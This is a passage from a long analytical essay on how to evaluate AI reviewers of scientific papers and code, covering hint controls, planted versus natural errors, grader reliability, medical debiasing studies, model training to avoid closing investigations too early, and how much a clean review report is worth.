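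| Control | In the drug trial example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same hint on a sound item | "Check the total in the table on page 11", in a copy where the total is 412 | The hint makes the reviewer complain more |
| A hint that names the wrong place | "Check the total in the table on page 6", in the flawed copy | Any specific request makes the reviewer more careful, or a wrong one distracts it |
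| Neutral text of equal length | "This report describes a trial in four hospitals" | Extra wording changes the review by itself |
| Repeated runs | The same request several times | The gain was luck |

The figure study most needs the first control. Naming the flawed figure raised the share of reviews that expressed a concern about it from 19.9% to 82.3%. But a model asked to discuss a particular figure may criticise it even if it is sound, so naming a sound figure might produce nearly as many concerns. That result wouldn't negate the gain in correct diagnoses, because it's hard to describe a specific conflict correctly by luck. The control would, however, show how many false contradictions a reader has to sort through for each real one. Zhang and colleagues had already paired flawed figures in 25 manuscripts with the nearest sound figure or table of the same kind, to compare how often reviews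 mentioned them, so they could name the sound ones in prompts with little extra work.

Other studies could add the control just as easily. Alharbi's study and PCBench, the set of flawed mathematics problems, both include sound items, so the researchers would only need to include the instruction to check with those items too.

When the flawed and sound copies differ only in the error, the grader can use a stricter test. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of training models to find security flaws, checks whether the model still reports a specific flaw after it is repaired. Most of the models in Fort's test of repaired code failed this check. But a model could pass and still invent other flaws, so a tester should also count every false report.

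Evaluations should count false complaints per document. With Zubeldia and colleagues' long instructions, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about 15 clean machine-learning papers, compared with 12 with only the short request. But its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the share that was false, which is the study's measure, rose from 9% to 13%. An editor would still have had fewer false complaints to deal with.

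An evaluation can test whether the location in a hint matters by including hints that name the wrong place. If sending the reviewer to page 6 helps it find the error on page 11, the hint has probably just made it more careful. If the wrong hint lowers detection instead, a test with only correct hints would have missed that harm. Zhang and colleagues included this control when they drew a border around an unrelated figure, but not when they named figures in the prompt.

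Neutral text matters most when the hint is long. A fair match for Zubeldia and colleagues' 978 lines of instructions would be 978 lines about how to lay out a referee report. Comparing results from the two would show how much of the gain came from the advice. The tester should also report the rate with no added text, since neutral text can itself lower accuracy, as it did in Li and colleagues' study.

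Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models identical pages twice, the detection rate for a paper changed by 3.5 points on average. The 2.7-point gain from asking for a check is smaller than that, while the gain from naming the figure is far larger. Repetition also shows whether a reviewer that missed an error ever finds it without a hint. A reviewer with a 20% chance of finding an error in each run has a 67% chance of finding it at least once in five runs. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and they caught no additional errors in the extra runs. Gemma, however, missed the FreeBSD flaw once and then found it 17 times in a row.

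If a tester gives the hint only for errors that the reviewer missed the first time, the tester also needs new runs without the hint on those same errors. Suppose the reviewer finds each error half the time, by chance. A second run with a useless hint would then find half of the missed errors, and the hint would seem to raise the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Repeated runs on the same documents are no substitute for more documents. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments from only 19 tasks, so one unusually hard task affects hundreds of judgments. They therefore treated the task as the unit when they calculated uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with papers.

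### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error comes with a known answer and a matching clean copy, but it may not resemble the errors that researchers make. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI reviewer on both kinds of error. It caught more than 70% of planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims, but only 16% of the errors that had led authors to withdraw papers, or 26% under looser grading.

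That gap is large, but planting may not account for all of it. The planted errors were in machine-learning papers, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, and the 70% applies only to the most central contradictions. People who read 50 of the planted errors also judged that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

Natural errors are also a biased sample, because a tester can use only those that someone has already found. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that people had caught in a model's code with bugs that programmers had inserted. The natural bugs were usually easier for people to spot and less severe. The inserted bugs were harder partly because the researchers asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Bugs selected this way are useful for training,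 but they make that critic look worse than it would on bugs chosen without regard to its performance.

Dycke and Gurevych say a planted edit should damage the paper's soundness, change nothing else, read plausibly, and belong to a varied set. Variety matters because reviewers find some kinds of error far more often than others, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Litvak suggests estimating how common each kind is from what reviewers find. If a reviewer catches 10% of planted causal errors and 50% of planted numerical ones, and then finds 5 causal and 50 numerical errors in real papers, the true totals would be about 50 and 100. The calculation assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted errors of the same kind, which is in doubt. It also fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches.

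Testers can use both planted and naturally occurring errors, each for what it measures best. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used 90 planted mistakes to estimate how many errors its AI checker would find. The researchers also checked all 316 complaints the checker made about 60 published papers to estimate how many were justified. Every paper in that sample had at least one potentially substantive complaint, so the sample can't show how often the checker raises a false alarm on a sound paper.

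Evaluations can use the flawed and corrected versions of a program or preprint. The error is natural, and the corrected version serves as a clean control. However, this only works for errors that someone has already found, and the revision may have changed other things too.

### Graders and incomplete answer keys

A lenient grader can make hints seem more helpful than they are, which may have happened in the figure study. People therefore need to check a sample of the grader's decisions in every condition.

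The sample should also include near misses, such as reviews that criticise the right passage for the wrong reason. Teo and colleagues tested their grader, OpenAI's o3, on reviews of papers with no planted error, and it correctly found no match 99.9% of the time. That test is easier than one with near misses, because few of those reviews would have come close to describing an error that wasn't there. The grader also recognised only 86.8% of the genuine detections, so it would tend to understate a good reviewer's success.

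It's sometimes unclear whether a reviewer's complaint matches the known error. One author withdrew a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The AI reviewer had complained that the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, whose correctness the paper had not convincingly established. The strict grader did not count this as a match. A reader might reasonably say that the complaint warned about Lemma 9 without identifying the flaw, so it makes sense to report both the strict and the loose match rates, as Teo and colleagues did.

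Real papers also contain errors that aren't in the answer key, and finding one shouldn't count as a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted complaints about clean copies into confirmed issues, false alarms and ambiguous cases. For mathematical complaints, they used the mathematics checker from Skepthical, their own AI reviewer and one of the systems under test. The checker might share Skepthical's blind spots and accept some of its mistaken complaints. An independent checker could rule this out.

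The number of errors planted in each copy also matters. Litvak planted ten in each paper, while Zubeldia and colleagues planted only four. They found that the severity of the other errors in a copy didn't affect whether a reviewer detected a given one, but they couldn't test whether the presence of other errors did. Finding one error might make a reviewer more suspicious of the rest, or satisfied enough to stop looking. Planting a single error avoids this problem but requires many more papers.

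### Memory, web searches and suspicion

A reviewer might find a planted error by remembering the original paper, so Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers that came out after every model's training data ended. An agent with web access could still download the original and compare it with the altered version. Claude Code had web access in their study, but its logs for the astrophysics papers show that it never retrieved a paper. Teo and colleagues turned off web search for the withdrawn papers because the authors' reasons for withdrawing them are online.

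Natural errors from peer review carry a similar risk, because some conferences publish their reviews and a model may have seen them in training. Such exposure can't have helped much in the figure study, because the models found so few conflicts unprompted. Publishing a test also makes it less useful for later models, although Litvak argues that anyone can repeat the exercise with new papers.

Clumsy editing can also give an error away, because a sentence that reads oddly gives the reviewer a target hint that the tester didn't intend. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models found it difficult, but larger ones did steadily better, so a stronger reviewer may notice an edit that a weaker one misses. Dycke and Gurevych also made edits that didn't affect the science, such as changes to spelling or layout, to see how much editing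 alone changed a review. A tester could make a similar harmless edit to the same passage in the clean copy, so that signs of editing no longer distinguish it from the flawed one.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested, which is in effect a hint that an error exists. Clean controls can't fully correct for this, because the model might check every paper more carefully or complain more readily than it would in ordinary use, and the comparison between flawed and sound copies would still look normal. Realistic requests and a high proportion of sound papers should reduce the suspicion. The tester can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though finding none is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

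### A model protocol

1. Choose 100 complete papers that are newer than the model's training data. Plant one error in each, including some omissions, and make a clean copy with a harmless edit to the same passage.
2. Try out the errors on a different model, and replace those that it always finds or that people find unnatural.
3. Review both copies under six conditions: a neutral request alone, with irrelevant text, with a general instruction, with the right place named, with a wrong place named, and with both the general instruction and the right place. Start a fresh conversation each time, turn off web access, and run every condition three times.
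4. Hide the condition from the graders as far as possible. Have them record whether the review reports an error in the chosen passage, whether it names the planted error, and how many false complaints it makes elsewhere.
5. Have people check at least 50 accepted and 50 rejected reviews from each condition, with plenty of near misses among them.
6. Report the hit and false-alarm rates for every condition before the hint gain, ratio, d′ and c. Calculate the uncertainty by paper.
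7. Repeat the comparison on natural errors, preferably ones with a corrected version.

Steps 1 to 3 produce 3,600 reviews for each model. These would cost about $1,100 per model at the rate Litvak paid for GPT-5.5 in June 2026, which was about $0.30 per paper. The human checking would probably cost far more.

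## Whether the missing hint can be supplied without knowing the error

A tester can name page 11 because the tester put the error there, but an editor with a newly submitted trial report doesn't know where any errors are. The editor could give the reviewer general advice or a list of mistakes found in other papers, let the reviewer guess where to look, or have everything checked. Doctors have the same difficulty, since a colleague who could say "think of glioblastoma" would have to suspect it already. Medical educators have therefore tested several substitutes for such a specific hint.

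### Warning people about bias

The simplest substitute for a hint is to warn doctors that they tend to stop too early and teach them to notice when they do. Croskerry has promoted this approach as "cognitive forcing strategies". *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of them learned about two biases, including satisfaction of search, and practised countering them. The other 46 used the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed cases on a computer.

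Two of the cases had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated finger joint in a hand that also had a broken bone. The seminar made little difference in these cases, where 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis. About half of those who looked got it right. Two other cases had only one diagnosis and served as controls. In these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second diagnosis that didn't exist. The students were evidently willing to report a second problem but poor at telling whether there was one, and advice to keep looking doesn't help them tell.

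The study could easily have missed an improvement of less than 20 percentage points. The researchers trained the first eight groups of students to come through the department and used the next three for comparison, rather than assigning students at random.

Perhaps three weeks was too long to remember a warning. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial that instead showed the warning with each case. Doctors and medical students worked through ten cases designed to mislead them, and half the participants had to complete a checklist called SLOW, which prompted them to consider the opposite and the worst case. Participants with the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without it got 3.1. On a case about diagnostic momentum, four of the 37 people with the checklist were right, as were three of the 37 without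 it. About three quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial is weak evidence either way. But in separate interviews, doctors felt that the tool had made them more accurate, which is a reason not to judge such tools by how much people like them.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an exception, a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases after training in cognitive biases. The trial covered only one condition, bipolar disorder in children, so the training may have given them a better idea of what to watch for than a general warning would.

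### Thinking again about the same case

Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed a more demanding exercise called guided reflection. A doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor does the same for some alternatives and ranks them all. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) describes the benefits as small but reasonably consistent. It adds that reflection doesn't work when clinicians choose which cases to review. In that situation, they still need a hint about which diagnoses to doubt.

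Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit from guided reflection even when they chose the cases. They gave 186 students four cases each. The group that wrote down a first impression was right 47% of the time. The groups that reflected on two or six alternatives gave the right final diagnosis 42% and 41% of the time, respectively.

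Yet the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the reflecting students' lists in about 70% of cases. This is partly because they had more guesses, but they often wrote down the right answer and then rejected it. When they changed their minds, they went from wrong to right 30 times and from right to wrong 40 times. A colleague who says "think of glioblastoma" also implies that there is some reason to take it seriously, which students don't learn from an alternative they list only because the exercise requires two.

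Second thoughts helped much more in a study of kidney specialists and residents. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, report that the specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Of the changes between right and wrong, 96% were from wrong to right. But the doctors gave their first diagnosis from a brief description and received the rest of the case before reconsidering. No group received the extra findings without instructions on how to analyse them. Most of the improvement may well have come from the new evidence.

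### Checklists and specific knowledge

A checklist can also list things to examine. Sibbald and colleagues compared this kind with a checklist about bias. They had 61 residents and cardiology trainees interpret 20 electrocardiograms and then check each interpretation. One group was told only to check carefully. Another was given questions such as "Was my judgment affected by any cognitive biases?" The third was given a list of features to examine, including the heart's rate and rhythm.

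Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, even on the ten tracings chosen to mislead. Participants changed only 97 of their 1,220 interpretations, and these averaged 1.87 errors before the check and 1.86 after. The less experienced residents made fewer errors with the feature list when the patient's notes suggested a wrong diagnosis (1.34 per tracing, compared with 1.84), but this is one subgroup among several.

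The same feature list had worked in an earlier study by Sibbald's group, included in AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, in which cardiology trainees made 0.39 errors with the checklist and 1.04 without it. Sibbald and colleagues point out that the earlier tracings were more complex, and so may have left more to correct. The AHRQ publication also includes a checklist for heart examinations that raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using it. As with the kidney specialists, a second look seems to help most when it comes with new evidence.

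Sibbald and colleagues cite an experiment by Norman and others in which people reading electrocardiograms went through the features before forming any idea of the diagnosis. This increased errors.

The clearest success came from teaching doctors about particular diseases. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 91 residents in Brazil. In a two-hour session, the residents compared diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, listed the findings that distinguish them, and checked their lists against experts' answers. A week later, they read about a patient with a disease such as hepatitis, then diagnosed other patients who resembled that one but had different diseases.

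Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on these patients, while those who had studied the other group scored 0.24. When no similar case had come first, the session made no clear difference (0.36 with it and 0.41 without). The knowledge seems to have protected them from a misleading example rather than making them better at diagnosis in general. This supports Norman's view that knowledge matters more than warnings about bias. But the researchers could choose what to teach because they knew which diseases would be in the test. A hospital can teach its doctors about diseases they often confuse, but only if someone has noticed the confusion.

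### Letting the model choose what to check

An AI reviewer could try to make its own target hint. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two stages. A model first read the whole manuscript and ranked the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims. It then received its top three, with their pages, and an instruction to check them for contradictions. This used about twice as many tokens as an ordinary review, but the models diagnosed 4.8% of the conflicts, hardly more than they did without a hint.

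One problem was the shortlist, which contained the flawed figure in 34% of runs and would have contained it in 58% if all five choices had counted. Authors and reviewers presumably check the central figures most carefully, so importance may be a poor guide to where errors remain.

But a better shortlist wouldn't have been enough. In the 64 runs where the top three included the flawed figure, the models diagnosed 6% of the conflicts. When the researchers named only that figure for the same models and papers, the rate was 16%, or 20% when they also asked the models to check it. Checking three figures at once may have divided the models' attention, though this comparison was small and unplanned.

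If the models had checked each shortlisted figure as well as they checked a named one, they would have diagnosed about 20% of the conflicts in the 34% of runs where the shortlist included the right figure. In the other runs, they would have diagnosed about 4%, as they actually did. The overall rate would have been roughly 10%, twice that of an ordinary review and half that of a review with the figure named. Zhang and colleagues suggest ranking figures by how likely they are to contradict the text and checking each one separately, but neither improvement has been tested.

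### Checking every part

If a model can't choose the right part to check, it could check every part. This doesn't require knowing where the error is, and it removes the shortlist's main weakness, but it gives the reviewer many more chances to be wrong.

Suppose a paper has 200 parts that could each contain an error, and only one does. A model checks each part separately and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. It will produce about ten false reports (199 × 0.05) and at most one true one. If the paper has no errors, the chance that the model reports none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 30,000, assuming the false alarms are independent.

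The result depends much more on the false-alarm rate than that 5% might suggest:

| False alarms per sound part | False reports in the paper | Share of reports that are true, if the check catches 80% of errors | Share that are true, if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 2 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 80% | 50% |

The models in the figure study detected about 20% of the contradictions when told which figure was involved. Their false-alarm rate on sound figures is unknown, but they often claimed a contradiction while missing the real one.

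Some errors also don't belong to a single part. In the drug trial report, the table and the abstract are each fine on their own. To find the missing 20 patients by brute force, a model would have to compare every part with every other, and 200 parts make 19,900 pairs. At the same false-alarm rate, that would produce almost 1,000 false reports. The model could instead check each part against the whole paper, but then it would have to search the paper 200 times. At the $0.30 per review that Litvak paid, this would cost about $60 per paper. Neither method would reliably find an omission.

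*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that checking parts in isolation makes faults harder to find. The paper compares AI systems that look for the cause of failures in online services made up of many small programs. One system, which assigned a separate agent to each recorded step in the handling of a request, identified the faulty program in 53% of 500 cases. Three general-purpose agents, which chose what to examine next as evidence came in, identified it in 78% to 80% of cases with the same underlying model. The general-purpose agents also processed about twice as much text, and the systems differed in other ways, so isolation may not be the only reason for the gap.

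### When a test can sort the reports

Ten false reports don't matter much if someone can dismiss each one quickly. With an 80% detection rate, the invented paper produces 10.8 reports on average. If a program can test each report in a minute, sorting them takes 11 minutes. If a specialist needs two hours for each, it takes more than 21 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the error isn't among them. Checking everything is therefore worthwhile when

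chance of catching the error × harm avoided > cost of the scan + number of reports × cost of checking one.

Most papers may not contain a serious error, which reduces the left side further but leaves the right side almost the same.

The test must also be good at rejecting false reports. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true ones and only 1% of the false ones. On average, 0.72 true reports and 0.1 false ones remain, so the share that are true rises from 7% to 88%. Having the same model reread its reports also takes little effort, but the model may repeat the misunderstanding that produced them, whereas running a program gives the reviewer new evidence.

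Software suits this approach best. To check a model's report that an input will crash a program, someone can run the program with that input. Without such a test, someone has to read the code, as clearbluejar did to find one real defect among 30 reports. A reported error can be real even if no test reproduces it, so this method reduces false alarms but also misses some real errors.

Errors in papers vary more in how they can be checked. A script can add up the patients in the trial's table and compare the total with the number in the abstract, but deciding whether a footnote explains the difference takes judgment. The only real test of a conclusion that reverses cause and effect may be another experiment.

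### Lists of past mistakes

A reviewer could look for the kinds of mistakes that reviewers or authors have made before, rather than checking everything. Lu and colleagues studied 154 failed investigations by agents that investigate software failures and identified 12 recurring mistakes, such as treating missing data as a sign of health or never comparing the software failure with a period when the system worked. In about a third of these investigations, the agent kept an early idea despite later evidence against it.

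The researchers turned the list into prompts and tools called DiagGuard. DiagGuard has the agent audit itself before it starts, gives it an overview of the available data before its first query, and adds another check before it commits to an answer. None of this reveals the fault. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of system, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for a system that had been right only 3.5% of the time.

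In the most careful comparison, Lu and colleagues ran one agent five times on 400 failures. Its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 47.6% with the two self-checks alone, to 48.0% with the data overview alone, and to 52.5% with the self-checks and overview together. The self-checks also nearly doubled the amount of text the agent processed, so the extra processing might explain some of their benefit.

DiagGuard mainly made agents gather evidence they would otherwise have skipped. It didn't reduce the share of runs in which an agent misinterpreted its data (11.8% without it, 13.6% with it). Naming a figure had a similar limit, because the models then often looked at the right thing but misread it.

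Every case in these tests also contained a fault, so the agents already knew that something was wrong and couldn't raise a false alarm about a healthy system. *Critical or Compliant?* gives better evidence about false alarms, since definitions of three kinds of error helped its AI judge without adding any false alarms. Lists of kinds of error are the most promising general hints, but they can only cover kinds that someone has already found.

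### A reviewer without the earlier conclusion

If a reviewer misses errors because it has already settled on an answer, another reviewer who never saw that answer might do better. There is some evidence for this. The models in Tsui's study corrected errors in a user's message far more often than the same errors in their own replies, and o1-mini made better diagnoses from finished conversations with biased patients. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* reports that the firm's AI audits of software work better when a different agent or model reviews the first one's findings. The firm sells the auditing tool and gives no figures, and it says it doesn't know whether the effect is real or what causes it.

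The same article describes a success without a fresh reviewer. Two cryptographers, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, had announced an important result, but Google's Gemini found a flaw in their paper that they couldn't repair. The prompt had Gemini review the paper and then review its own review, twice over. Gemini also raised less relevant issues. The article doesn't make clear how many of its complaints were false, and one success can't show how often the method works.

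A fresh reviewer isn't committed to the earlier conclusion but still doesn't know where to look. The models in the figure study were all fresh reviewers, and without a hint they missed nearly all the conflicts. Several reviewers might find more errors than one would, depending on how often they miss the same ones.

### Training a model when to close a case

A model could also learn to recognise when it hasn't yet seen enough evidence. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained models to investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. Their 731 cases came mostly from official investigations, many of which had ended without establishing a cause. The model receives a short description, a few items of evidence and neutral titles for the rest. It requests more items over up to 15 turns, then either closes the case with a conclusion or leaves it open and lists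 what is missing.

In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit some trees. A later test found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, treated the weak cylinder as an established engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise reason couldn't be determined, but it also closed the case.

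Bi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 545 example investigations, most of which GPT-6 Sol built from the official reports and their conclusions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly closing cases or leaving them open, with small penalties for faults such as missing citations. The table shows results on 64 new cases, 23 of which should have been closed.

| Model | Closed cases it should close | Left open cases it should leave open | Named the right cause | Named the right cause without overstating the evidence |
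|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81% | 19% | 54% | 3% |
| After training on examples | 45% | 94% | 56% | 43% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 81% | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, untrained | 100% | 59% | 84% | 9% |

The untrained Qwen model closed about four fifths of both the cases it should have closed and those it should have left open. Training on examples made it close far fewer of both. Reinforcement learning then restored the correct closures while keeping most of the reduction in wrong ones. Average accuracy across the two kinds of case rose from 50% to 69% after the first stage and to 83% after the second.

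That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignores the evidence and uses only the source of the case also scores 83%. The rule works because investigations of vehicle defects in the collection nearly always end without a cause, while those by some transport boards usually find one. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers calculated accuracy within each source, where the rule scores 50%. The untrained model scored 48%, and the two trained versions scored 60% and 74%.

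They also compared removing the evidence that supported a conclusion with removing the same number of other items. The version trained on examples closed 26% of cases without the supporting evidence and 52% without the other items. The untrained model closed 87% and 93%, so it closed almost as often without the supporting evidence. The version with reinforcement learning closed 61% and 77%, a smaller difference than for the version trained on examples, perhaps because its reward depended on the decision and not on the reasons for it. The test had only 23 cases, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

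Instructions were a poor substitute for training. When Bi and colleagues told the untrained model to keep a running list of hypotheses like those in the training examples, its average accuracy reached only 55%, and it still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt did more to reduce false answers on exam questions, but those questions only required the model to reject a few options, not judge a whole investigation. When Bi and colleagues' training didn't include examples of open cases, the model never left a case open when it should have.

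The share of answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35% after training on examples. GPT-6 Sol both built the examples and judged the answers, which may have favoured the trained model. With Claude Sonnet 5, a more lenient judge, the share still fell from 81% to 11%.

Training improved the model's decisions about when to stop, but barely improved its ability to find the cause. It could still help with discovery if leaving a case open led the model to produce its own next hint. That hint would have to give an investigator something specific to look for, such as the engine's missing maintenance records, rather than state only that more evidence is needed. The model trained on examples named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Gemini described the gaps much better, but it closed 17 of the 41 cases it should have kept investigating.

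## What a clean report from an unsupervised AI reviewer is worth

An AI reviewer that stops too early may leave only a clean report, meaning one that lists no errors. The reader then can't tell whether the work is sound or the reviewer looked in the wrong places, whereas a model that closes an investigation too early still leaves a conclusion for someone to dispute. Stopping too early is riskiest in unsupervised review, where nobody else examines the work before someone relies on it.

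The argument for distrusting such reports has three premises:

1. Tests that include hints overstate how many errors a reviewer finds without them.
2. An unsupervised reviewer has nobody to give it a hint.
3. People read a clean report as a sign that the work is sound.

If all three premises are true, people who judge AI reviewers by tests with hints will find clean reports more reassuring than they should. The first and third premises need evidence. The second is true almost by definition, although a crashing program or a puzzled reader can sometimes serve as a hint.

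### What AI reviewers find without a hint

The figure study supports the first premise, since its models diagnosed 4.3% of the conflicts without a hint and 20.4% once the researchers named the figure. Several larger tests come close to measuring unprompted discovery directly, so there is no need to infer it from tests with hints.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two AI models to plant errors in machine-learning papers that a leading conference had accepted. Each error undermines one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits, which left 713 paper-error pairs. Five models, all since superseded, then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error.

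| Model | Error in the top 3 passages | Error in the top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with ten guesses, the best model missed three in five of the planted errors. If it listed ten passages each time and at most one contained the planted error, only about one in 26 of the listed passages was a correct guess. Some of the rest may have contained other errors, though the papers had already passed peer review.

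The researchers got these rates by giving the models a general but explicit instruction to find errors. A neutral request for a review might well have produced lower rates. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a review and did better when asked to find errors.

The results were better in the test by Litvak, who planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table shows eight of the eleven systems, including two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

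| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
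| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so some of them may have had a lower threshold for reporting. Without a count of false alarms, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from greater sensitivity. Litvak also warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors.

The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms, and its detection rates varied even more widely. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers, the field those reviews came from. GPT-5.5 found 63.9% with the one-sentence request and 81.1% with the 978 lines of instructions. With the one-sentence request, Claude Opus 4.7 found 43.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%.

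These rates may be slightly too high. One of the researchers rechecked the AI graders' verdicts on a single astrophysics paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the graders had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

### Why the scores differ so widely

Model quality explains only part of the spread, because the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. GPT-5.4 caught 60 of Litvak's errors with its reasoning mode off, but diagnosed the conflict in only two of 241 reviews in the figure study. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 of Litvak's errors but, with the short request, only about 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers.

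One reason is that the errors differ. Many of the conflicts in the figure study appear only in a drawing, whereas Litvak created errors by altering or deleting text. Testers also decide how hard their errors will be to find. The score of 71 is for the set that Litvak kept after discarding an easier one, so it is weak evidence about errors in general.

Serious errors aren't necessarily easier to find. In the machine-learning papers, the AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found an average of 71% of the mildest general errors, such as typos and repeated words, but only 45% of those at the next level of severity, which included methods that contradict the results. These averages leave out the two weakest systems. A reviewer that corrects a paper's spelling may therefore still have missed a contradiction between its methods and results.

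Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. GPT-5's score in *FLAWS* doubled when it could name ten passages instead of three. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper at its best setting, and any of them could count as a hit. The figure study counted only a diagnosis of one particular conflict.

The paper's field matters too. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers and 58% of those in machine-learning papers. Some of the machine-learning errors were easier to find, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. But after adjusting for this, Zubeldia and colleagues found that it explained only about a quarter of the gap between fields across the three models they tested this way. They think the models also know the machine-learning literature better. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, which has to download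 and read the cited papers, had a much smaller gap, finding 47% of the errors in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning.

An editor therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one of these tests holds for another journal. The only reliable way to measure the rate there is to plant errors in the kind of paper that the journal receives.

### The chance of an error after a clean report

A detection rate alone doesn't show how likely a paper is to be sound after a clean report. That also depends on how many papers had errors to begin with. Let p be the share of papers with a serious error and d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If each flawed paper has one error and the reviewer never raises a false alarm, then

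chance of an error after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of papers that are flawed but get a clean report. The denominator is that share plus the share of papers that are sound, all of which get a clean report.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. A reviewer that catches 71% of them flags 213 papers and passes 787, of which 87 are flawed. The chance of an error after a clean report is therefore 87/787, or 11%. Here is the same calculation with detection rates from the different tests:

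| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Figure study, no hint | 29% |
| 20.4% | Figure study, figure named | 25% |
| 39.1% | *FLAWS*, best model with ten guesses | 21% |
| 71% | Litvak, best system | 11% |

The table shows that a clean report from a reviewer with a detection rate of 4.3% provides almost no reassurance. It can't be used to rank the reviewers, because the errors in the tests were so different, and the starting figure of 30% is invented.

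The table also weakens the original argument a little. Someone who used the figure study's rate with the hint instead of the rate without it would expect a 25% chance of an error rather than 29%, a small mistake. Treating a clean report as proof that the paper is sound would be a much larger mistake, even if the higher rate were correct.

The first premise matters more when hints produce nearly perfect scores, as they did in the dispute over Claude Mythos, where every model recognised the FreeBSD flaw when shown the function in isolation. A reader who inferred a 95% detection rate from this would expect a clean report to leave a 2% chance of an error. If the true detection rate without the hint were close to zero, the chance would still be close to 30%, as it was before the review.

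For a clean report to leave less than a 5% chance of a serious error, a reviewer would need to catch about 88% of errors. None of the individual systems in these three tests caught that many overall. If only 5% of papers had a serious error, a detection rate of 71% would bring the chance down to 1.5%, but mostly because so few papers had errors to begin with.

#### False alarms and long reports

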